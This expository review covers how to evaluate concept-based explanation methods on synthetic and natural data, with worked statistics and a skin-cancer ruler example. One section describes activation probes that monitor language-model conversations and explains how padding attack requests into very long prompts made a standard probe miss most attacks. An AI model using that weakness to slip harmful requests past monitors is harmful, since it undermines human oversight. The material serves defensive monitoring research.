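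Elements therefore predicted three problems that also occur in real images. The experiments all used the same kind of CAV, so they didn't test whether one concept method is less prone to these problems than another.

### Robots with a missing concept

Skirzyński and colleagues designed their benchmarks around two practical uses of concept bottleneck models, partly because of flaws they had found in existing concept datasets. In the decision-support benchmark, a model sorts cartoon robots into two types, Glorps and Drents. A person can easily check whether a robot has antennae or pointy feet, but can't tell its type without the model.

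The 7,680 different robots are built from nine body parts. Researchers can change the rule that determines a robot's type, how common each robot is, and how finely the parts are divided into concepts. They can also introduce wrong or missing labels, lower the image resolution, or replace the images with text or tables.

In the main experiment, Skirzyński and colleagues left out a concept. The rule depends on whether a robot's feet are pointy or flat. Feet come in ten shapes, but only six appear in the training images. An annotator who saw only these images might list the six shapes as separate concepts. In the test set, 40% of the robots have one of the other four shapes, for which all six concepts are false.

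With the right concepts, a standard concept bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate, and 92.0% accurate after a perfect expert had corrected the concepts of the uncertain robots. An ordinary neural network was 88% accurate. With the incomplete concepts, the same corrections raised accuracy from 77.6% to only 85.7%. This lower accuracy was almost entirely due to errors on robots with unfamiliar feet. After all corrections, accuracy on those robots was 77% with the incomplete concepts and 91% with the right ones. On the other robots, it was 92% and 93%, respectively.

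Skirzyński and colleagues also tested three architectures that can pass information from the image to the final prediction without using the listed concepts. A CEM represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of yes or no. A ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution, and an ECBM learns concepts and labels jointly. None beat the ordinary network when the concepts were incomplete. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could tell pointy feet from flat ones with 99% accuracy, so the CEM did contain the missing information. But probes trained on familiar feet were only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones, so the CEM's label predictor had probably not learned to use that information.

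Skirzyński and colleagues advise against using the benchmarks for ranking, and their own results support this. The table shows accuracy after perfect corrections. For the last column, they changed the rule so that one type of robot became rare.

| Architecture | Right concepts | Incomplete concepts | Right concepts, rare type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 85.7% | 97.3% |
| CEM | 89.2% | 87.6% | 95.9% |
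| ProbCBM | 90.2% | 86.1% | 91.6% |
| ECBM | 91.0% | 84.3% | 93.7% |

The rank correlation between the first two columns is −0.8, so removing a concept almost reversed the ranking. The correlation between the first and last columns is 0.4. Some of the differences are within the margin of error, but chance would not easily explain the standard model's lead over the CEM with the right concepts or its deficit with the incomplete ones. If the ranking changes this much between versions of the robot task, a researcher is unlikely to be able to use it to predict the ranking on skin lesions without knowing which version resembles them.

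The benchmark was more useful for finding causes. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the questions about concepts correctly, but the standard model gained 42% as much from the expert as from perfect corrections, and only 11% as much from the language model. The language model's mistakes were mostly about knees, the concept that needed correction most often, because the robots' knees are almost invisible at low resolution. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the expert's and language model's answers about knees, the gains reversed.

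They found a similar problem when they forced the model to ignore knees, which a practitioner might do after seeing knees on both types of robot. This improved accuracy before any corrections, but the model gained only one or two points when a person corrected every concept, compared with about eight for the unconstrained model. A benchmark without human corrections would have ranked the constrained model higher, even though it was worse for use with them.

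### A prediction checked on real images

Skirzyński and colleagues checked one finding on real data by comparing concept labels from people with labels from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Models trained on CLIP's labels became less accurate when someone corrected their concepts. The table shows accuracy before and after correcting every concept perfectly. For the robots, both columns use the same incomplete concepts, with exact labels in place of human ones.

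| Dataset | Human or exact labels | CLIP labels |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 77.6% → 85.7% | 71.9% → 53.6% |
| Derm7pt (skin lesions) | 69.0% → 83.8% | 69.7% → 68.8% |
| CUB-200 (25 bird species) | 39.6% → 70.6% | 84.8% → 44.5% |

Corrections helped in the first column and hurt in the second on all three datasets. The loss on Derm7pt was tiny when every concept was correct, but about ten points with at most two corrections per image. The benchmark therefore predicted the direction of the effect but not its size. The result for birds comes from a single training run.

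Skirzyński and colleagues also used the robots to help explain the effect. They rounded each of the model's concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of the model's answers, but accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 11 points, compared with 15 when they supplied the correct answers. They conclude that the models rely on leakage, meaning that the exact score carries information about the label beyond whether the concept is present. A correction removes that information because it replaces the exact score.

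Some of the loss may come from how the corrections work. In the models trained on CLIP's labels, correcting a concept to "yes" or "no" sets it to the 95th or 5th percentile of its training scores, and such extreme values could distort the final prediction. Researchers could try less extreme values. They could also run the rounding test on any real dataset, because it doesn't require the correct concepts.

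The bird results show that a diagnosis alone isn't enough to decide which model to use. The model with CLIP labels was 84.8% accurate without corrections, better than the other model after every correction. It would be the better choice for an engineer who only wants a prediction, but a bad one if experts are supposed to correct it.

### Sudoku and the condition for transfer

In the benchmark for automation, a model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. Each of the 27 concepts indicates whether one row, column or block contains every digit once, and a board is valid only if all 27 are true. Skirzyński and colleagues can vary the handwriting, the resolution, the size of the board, the share of wrong labels and the small pencilled digits in some cells.

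The model may leave uncertain boards to a person, but it should be right on 99% of those it decides. At high resolution, the four concept-based architectures decided between 53% and 80% of the boards, while an ordinary network decided 2.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the concept-based models benefit from learning the constraints separately from the rule that combines them.

However, the comparison gives the concept-based models other advantages. Their detectors receive the digits already grouped by row, column and block, whereas the ordinary network must learn these groups from 600 training boards. They could also train for up to 100 passes through the data, compared with at most 20 for the ordinary network. These differences may explain part of the large gap.

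Small detection errors had a large effect on whole boards. Lowering the resolution reduced the standard model's accuracy on individual concepts from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. The share of boards the model could decide without help fell from 80% to 59%.

Skirzyński and colleagues expect a finding to transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. They give the example of checking documents, where a form may also be valid only if many conditions hold at once. This is a sensible condition, because an engineer can check it before she has any results on real data. But sharing one mechanism doesn't guarantee an effect of the same size. If errors in $m$ concepts were independent and each had probability $\epsilon$, the share of boards with an error would be

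$$1 - (1-\epsilon)^m$$

or about 50% and 89% at the two resolutions. The measured shares are much lower because the errors cluster. One misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block of the same board. On a form, a misread date might affect only one condition, so the same accuracy per condition could spoil many more forms than boards.

### Concept images from a text prompt

Collecting photographs of a concept is slow, but a text-to-image model can produce hundreds from a short description. In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examine whether such images can replace real ones. They chose 41 concepts, including 13 textures such as "cracked", 10 materials and 10 objects, with 3,860 real images in total. They generated 200 images per concept with each of three image generators and computed CAVs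 at two layers in each of four networks.

Their most direct comparison is the cosine between the CAV from generated images and the CAV from real ones. Both CAVs use the same negative images, which complicates the result. Suppose that a concept shifts activations by a unit vector $h$, and that one generator's images all share a polished look, which adds a unit vector $s$ at right angles to $h$. If the negatives are real photographs, the real pattern-CAV is $h$ and the generated one is $h + s$. Their cosine is 0.71, even though the generator depicts the concept perfectly. Two unrelated concepts from this generator would have CAVs with a cosine of 0.5 because of their shared look. Using negatives from the same generator would remove $s$ from the generated CAV.

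Astolfi and colleagues also measure how similar two CAVs are when they come from separate samples of the same concept's images. If the negatives stay fixed, each sample has $u$ images, and the images' activations have total variance $V$ around their mean, this cosine is approximately

$$\frac{\lVert d\rVert^2}{\lVert d\rVert^2 + V/u}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the concept's mean and the negatives' mean. Suppose $\lVert d\rVert^2$ is 1, and $V$ is 10 for real images and 2 for more uniform generated ones. With 25 images per sample, the cosines are 0.71 and 0.93. The generated CAV is more stable, but only because the images lack variety. Astolfi and colleagues likewise treat a gap between the two curves as a sign that generated images may miss some of a concept's complexity.

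Astolfi and colleagues next compare the effect on explanations, such as how much "dotted" contributes to the class "dalmatian". Agreement between TCAV scores is weaker evidence because they ignore the size of the sensitivity. For example, if a class score has the gradient (1, 1) for every image, the CAVs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a TCAV score of 1, although they are orthogonal. They also use Visual-TCAV, which estimates the size of the contribution and should distinguish such cases better.

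For a final check, the researchers use an image generator to remove the concept from photographs of the class, then measure how much the concept's importance falls using each CAV. In one example, the generator removes grass, plastic or roundness from a picture of a golf ball. Grass is easy to separate from the ball, but it is hard to say what a golf ball without roundness should look like. To validate the edits, the researchers test whether larger drops in importance go with larger drops in the network's confidence. An edit that damages the whole picture could lower both, so this check can't show that the generator removed only the concept.

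Astolfi and colleagues caution that using generated images to analyse models raises open questions. They describe an earlier study that compared CAVs from real and generated images, which found less agreement for complex concepts such as 3D objects and noted visible artifacts in some images. The researchers in that study also adapted the generator using a small set of real examples, which suggests that generated images could supplement a few real ones. For "ruler in a photograph of a mole", the engineer would have to check that the generator reproduces how clinics place and light their rulers.

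### Testing whether a ranking transfers

Researchers should test whether synthetic data predicts the best method by ranking the same methods on both kinds of data and comparing the rankings. Both rankings should use the same networks, number of labelled examples and measure of success, because changing any of these can change a ranking. AUROC is a suitable measure, but the cosine with the ground-truth direction isn't, because it requires matched pairs.

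Suppose that five methods rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on inserted rulers and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on natural ones. Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference $\delta_i$ between each method's two ranks:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 4}{5 \times 24} = 0.8$$

This correlation is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because a random order of the five methods would do at least as well about 7% of the time. Of the 120 possible orders, eight give a correlation of 0.8 or more: one matches the first ranking exactly, four differ from it by one swap of neighbours, and three differ by two separate swaps of neighbours.

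With three methods, even perfect agreement between the synthetic and real rankings would occur by chance one time in six. With ten, a correlation of 0.8 would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Testing more concepts makes each ranking more reliable, but it doesn't substitute for testing more methods. Adding slight variants of one method doesn't help much either, because their order may be mostly noise.

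None of the three projects above tested close to ten methods on both kinds of data. Nicolson and colleagues didn't rank methods, Skirzyński and colleagues compared two models on real images, and Astolfi and colleagues used two explanation methods. Pahde and colleagues tested five CAVs on both timestamps and band-aids, but four of them were filter-CAVs. Delzer and Bender's comparison of repair methods is about as large as the example. Chanin trained 35 sparse autoencoders, which would have been enough, but only on simulated activations.

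A ranking from synthetic data can also beat a random order and still lead to a poor choice of method. In the example, the best method on inserted rulers comes second on natural ones. If the top two methods have AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.94 on natural rulers, choosing the second hardly matters, but it does matter if they have 0.95 and 0.75. The rank correlation is 0.8 in both cases, so the engineer can't use it to tell how much worse her chosen method is.

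Researchers should also compare the rankings from two natural datasets. If the rankings of methods based on rulers from two hospitals correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 between the rankings from inserted and natural rulers would be as good as anyone could expect. Without that comparison, researchers might blame synthetic data for a disagreement that also exists between hospitals.

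## How should a method be chosen for a real deployment?

An engineer should first decide what she needs the method to do, because the method with the best evidence for finding rulers isn't the one with the best evidence for measuring their influence or removing it. She'll also have to test a few candidates on her own photographs, since nobody has compared enough methods on both synthetic and natural data to show that a ranking from synthetic data would hold on her photographs.

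| Job | What matters | Test that shows it | Methods with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inputs with the concept score above the rest | Average precision, or the share caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, on natural cases | Filter-CAVs, occasionally a single neuron; ordinary probes in language models |
| Measuring reliance | The direction matches the change that the concept causes | Cosine with the ground-truth direction; change in the output when someone adds the concept | Pattern-CAVs, if the concept doesn't tend to occur with others |
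| Removal | The direction contains the concept and little else | Accuracy with and without the artifact, and on cases that depend on valid features | Pattern-CAVs on inserted artifacts; no clear winner on natural ones |

*Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde et al.) suggests that filter-CAVs may suit detection and that pattern-CAVs may suit tasks where the direction itself matters. The results in the table are largely consistent with this advice. The paper's example of a use for filter-CAVs is a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, which scores each activation along a set of CAVs and trains a linear classifier on the scores. The classifier can compensate for CAVs that point somewhat in the wrong direction, but it needs scores that separate the inputs well.

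The evidence for the last two rows comes mostly from concepts that researchers inserted or rendered. If rulers in the engineer's clinic tend to appear with large moles, the filter-CAV may be closer to the true direction, at least according to the two-neuron calculations. A sensible precaution is to compute both CAVs. If they give opposite TCAV results, she should trust neither and test whether pasting rulers into photographs changes the diagnosis.

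### Probes trained on generated conversations

Companies that run language models want to monitor conversations for certain kinds of content, but having a second language model read everything is expensive. A probe is far cheaper because it reuses activations that the first model computes anyway.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations, such as those about medical or investment advice, in which a language model's answer could have serious consequences. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o write about 8,000 training messages. When they asked for examples directly, the messages relied too much on a few telltale words, so they had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one with high stakes and one with low, and then write a message for each in a specified language, tone, length and style.

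The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, an open language model from Meta. For most experiments, McKenzie and colleagues chose an attention probe, which scores each token and then takes a weighted average of the scores, with weights that depend on the activations. They tested it on six outside datasets, five of them natural, including medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, and social media posts about mental health. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too. McKenzie and colleagues then dropped the unclear cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

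The attention probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the six datasets. Asking Llama-3.3-70B whether a conversation was high-stakes worked better, with an AUROC of 0.929 or 0.970 (the paper reports both), but used roughly a million times as much computation. During development, the probe had scored above 0.95 on separate examples from four of the six datasets. The drop to 0.916 probably comes in part from the other two, which McKenzie and colleagues had held back until the end.

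One of those two was the collection of mental health posts, where the attention probe did worse than every language model in the comparison, even those with only a billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. Their tests within the generated data didn't reveal this weakness. When they trained the probe on messages in one language, tone, length or style and tested it on the others, its accuracy hardly changed. Varying the properties that researchers think of in advance is useful, but it can't replace a test on the data the probe will run on.

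The generated data would also have been a poor place to compare the probe with a simple baseline. A classifier that only counts words was 88.9% accurate on the training messages, so no method could have beaten it there by more than about 11 points. It treated "crisis" as a sign of high stakes and "whiskers" as a sign of low stakes. On the outside datasets, a similar word-based classifier did far worse than the attention probe. However, the probe can also depend on single words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, and changed its answer when the researchers removed the word "emergency".

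Generated data was more useful for training than for testing. Further training on as few as 32 examples from the outside datasets improved the probe, and with more examples it outperformed the best prompted language model. Even with 256 such examples, a probe first trained on the generated messages did better than one that wasn't. An engineer with a few dozen natural examples can therefore train a probe on generated data first, then on the natural examples.

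These results may somewhat overstate performance in real use. The test sets leave out conversations of middling or uncertain stakes, which are likely to be the hardest to classify. Because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, a probe could also score well by learning how GPT-4o applies the label "high-stakes". McKenzie and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand and found that people agreed with GPT-4o more than they agreed with one another, which makes this less worrying but doesn't rule it out.

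### When the inputs become much longer

A probe can also fail because the concept takes up a much smaller part of the input than it did in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The work was done at Google DeepMind and informed the probes that Google uses in its Gemini models.

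Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. Security experts had selected and labelled the attacks, and many of the harmless prompts came from real users. But Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, enough for several codebases. To test the probes on long prompts, the researchers placed short requests before, after or between pieces of publicly available code. The long attacks are therefore inserted concepts, although the requests in the long harmless prompts came from real users.

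The table shows how some of the detectors performed. Except in the one row marked otherwise, the probes were trained only on the training set of mostly short prompts.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
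| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The four attention probes differ by less than two points on short attacks, but the ordinary attention probe misses almost nine out of ten long ones. A likely reason is that the other tokens in a long prompt dilute the attack's signal. Suppose an attack shows up in a single token, and the probe gives that token 1,000 times the weight of any other. The token gets about half of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 0.1% in a prompt of 900,000.

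Using only the highest-scoring tokens avoids dilution but creates the opposite problem, because a long prompt contains more tokens that could score high by accident. If each token has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^n$$

for a prompt of $n$ tokens. This is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. The rest of the prompt can't dilute an attack in this case, and a single odd token usually matters less.

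The same dilution could happen with photographs. If a ruler affects only one of the 49 positions in a layer's grid, averaging over positions divides its effect by 49. For their medical CAVs, Pahde and colleagues take each feature's maximum over all positions, which avoids this dilution but could cause more false alarms in larger images. An engineer who trains on close-ups and later receives wider photographs should test for both dilution and false alarms.

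Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones and required knowing about the change in advance. In a separate test on public datasets, where the training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe did slightly better than the versions that use ten-token averages. An engineer who ranked the probes on such data would have preferred the ordinary attention probe, even though it misses most long attacks.

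No detector was best on every kind of data. On LLM-written conversations that only gradually turn into an attack, the preferred probe missed 26% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues chose their preferred probe after seeing the test results, which probably makes its figures look slightly better than they should. That effect is much too small to explain the difference between 3% and 88%.

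### How rare is the concept?

Half of the conversations in McKenzie and colleagues' test sets were high-stakes. Most concepts are much rarer in deployment, so a smaller share of the detector's flags will be correct there.

Suppose a probe catches 95% of the photographs with a ruler and wrongly flags 5% of the others. On a balanced benchmark with 5,000 of each, it flags 4,750 photographs correctly and 250 wrongly, so 95% of its flags are right. If only 100 of 10,000 photographs contain a ruler, it flags 95 correctly and 495 wrongly, so only 16% are right. In general, if a detector catches a share $r$ of the cases, wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, and the concept appears in a share $\pi$ of the inputs, the share of its flags that are right is

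$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

AUROC wouldn't reveal the difference, because it doesn't depend on how common the concept is.

A balanced benchmark can also rank the wrong method higher. Suppose a second probe catches 70% of the rulers but wrongly flags 0.5% of the other photographs. Its accuracy on the balanced benchmark is about 85%, compared with 95% for the first probe. On the 10,000 photographs, the second probe flags 70 correctly and about 50 wrongly, so about 59% of its flags are right.

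At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of low-stakes conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If 1 in 100 conversations were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's flags and 36% of the language model's would be correct.

Whether 16% or 30% is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged photographs. If a person checks each one, the engineer's first probe finds 95 of 100 rulers and leaves only 590 of the 10,000 photographs to check. If her software automatically deletes flagged photographs from the training data, she loses 495 good ones. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that even a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40% could be acceptable if a flag only triggers a closer look.

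To account for the rarity of attacks, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They used the probe alone for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty is large. In the engineer's case, a person could review the doubtful photographs instead of Flash.

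### A procedure for the skin-cancer classifier

Suppose the engineer wants to find the rulers in her 20,000 training photographs and stop them from affecting the diagnosis. She has a few dozen photographs that she knows contain rulers, and several candidate methods: a filter-CAV and a pattern-CAV, each with and without position-specific weights, and the best single neuron. She can run each method at three or four layers.

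She should begin with an inserted ruler, because this test takes little work and can expose a method that doesn't work at all. She pastes a clearly visible ruler into a random half of a few hundred photographs, computes each representation from some of the photographs, and tests it on the rest. If a method can't detect the ruler, its code may contain a mistake or the layer may be unsuitable, and she can drop that combination of method and layer. She shouldn't use this test to rank the methods that pass, because random insertion favours the pattern-CAV on direction, and a conspicuous ruler can hide differences in how well the methods detect it.

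Next, she should make the test harder by changing how often the rulers appear with large moles. She can choose the photographs so that a large mole appears in 80% of those with a pasted ruler and 20% of those without one, then test on photographs where these percentages are reversed. A method that detects rulers will keep most of its AUROC, while one that partly detects large moles will lose much of it.

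The two-neuron example shows how large the effect can be. In Case B, a ruler adds (1, 0), a large mole adds (0, 2), and the pattern-CAV is (1, 1.2). When the percentages are reversed, photographs with a ruler score 1 + 1.2 × 0.4 = 1.48 on average, and photographs without one score 1.2 × 1.6 = 1.92. The pattern-CAV would therefore usually rank photographs without a ruler above those with one. Along the filter-CAV, (10, 1.62), the averages are about 10.6 with a ruler and 2.6 without, so photographs with a ruler still score much higher.

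The engineer should also vary how the rulers look. She can paste in rulers of several colours and sizes, put some partly outside the frame, make others faint, and leave one style out of the training photographs to see whether each method still finds it. If her clinic's new camera takes wider pictures, she should include some small rulers.

The mental health posts show why the engineer still needs natural cases from the place of use, in her case photographs from the clinics where the classifier will run, labeled for whether they show a real ruler. She should choose thresholds on one part of these photographs and report results on another. She should also keep all of a patient's photographs in the same part, because two photographs of the same mole could otherwise end up in different parts. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem and had to remove 1,711 of their 2,147 long attack prompts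 because the short requests inside them matched ones in the training data.

The number of natural rulers limits how precisely she can compare methods. If a detector catches 95% of 100 rulers, the standard error of that figure is about 2.2 percentage points, and with 20 rulers it is about 4.9. She can estimate the false-alarm rate much more precisely, because photographs without rulers are plentiful. She should then use the formula above with the frequency of rulers she expects in the clinic.

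She should try simpler methods on the same photographs and use one if it does about as well. A short program that looks for evenly spaced parallel lines might find most rulers without using the network's activations. She should also try the single neuron. CAVs usually do better, but one neuron beat every CAV at finding pacemakers. Language-model engineers have a similar reason to try ordinary probes before they train a sparse autoencoder.

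She should also repeat any training that involves randomness. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points. Switching from the linear probe to the best architecture reduced the error more than 13 times as much as picking a good starting point typically did. It therefore makes sense to spend most effort trying different methods, but a single run of each could still rank two similar methods wrongly.

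The method that best detects a concept may not be the right one for removing it. Before repairing the network, the engineer should paste rulers into test photographs to check whether they change the diagnosis, since no repair is needed if they don't. If they do, she can repair one copy of the network with the filter-CAV and another with the pattern-CAV, then compare their accuracy on photographs with and without rulers.

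The engineer also has to check whether each repair suppressed valid features along with the ruler. Overall accuracy can hide this harm. If 10% of the test photographs show large melanomas, and the repair cuts the share of them that the network recognises from 90% to 70%, overall accuracy falls by only two percentage points when nothing else changes. A small gain elsewhere could hide even that. She should therefore compare results before and after the repair separately for melanomas and benign lesions, for large and small moles, and for lighter and darker skin. These photographs don't need to contain rulers. If the network has become worse at classifying large moles without rulers, the repair probably removed part of the "large mole" signal.

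### The cost of natural labels

The obvious objection to this procedure is that collecting natural labels takes a lot of work. If 1% of the 20,000 photographs contain rulers, the engineer would have to look through about 19,000 of them in random order to find 190. Anyone can recognise a ruler, but a concept such as "irregular streaks" needs a dermatologist. Synthetic tasks became popular partly because they avoid this work.

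Ranking the unlabelled photographs by concept score removes much of this work. A probe with the rates from the frequency example would flag 1,180 of the 20,000 photographs, of which 190 would contain rulers, so the engineer would look at about six photographs per ruler instead of 100. She can refit the CAV after each round of corrected labels, as Pahde and colleagues recommend in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*. She may also find rulers that earlier annotators missed.

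The engineer may not need to know about the rulers beforehand. Pahde and colleagues grouped melanoma photographs by how much each feature in a late layer had contributed to the prediction, and the photographs with rulers formed their own group. When they grouped the same photographs by heatmaps of the relevant pixels, the ones with rulers were spread across groups, possibly because the rulers appear in different places in the images. A person still has to look at each group and decide whether it shows an artifact or a valid sign of disease.

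A ranking is useful for collecting training examples but risky for building a test set. If the engineer labels only the photographs that her filter-CAV ranks highest, her test set will contain the rulers that this CAV can find and few of those it misses. The filter-CAV will then look better than it is, both in absolute terms and compared with the other methods. She can reduce the bias in the comparison by labelling the highest-ranked photographs from every candidate method, including the simple baseline.

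To find out what all the methods miss, she also needs to check a random sample of the photographs that none of them flagged, which still takes a lot of labelling. Suppose for simplicity that the candidates all flag the same 1,180 photographs, leaving 18,820. If she checks 1,000 of these at random and finds no ruler, the 95% confidence limit still allows rulers in about 0.3% of the unflagged photographs, or up to 56 of them. She can then say only that the methods caught at least 77% of the rulers, even if they actually caught 95%. Checking more of the photographs that scored just below the threshold would help if most of the missed rulers are there, but a ruler that looks unlike any in her training examples could be anywhere in the ranking.
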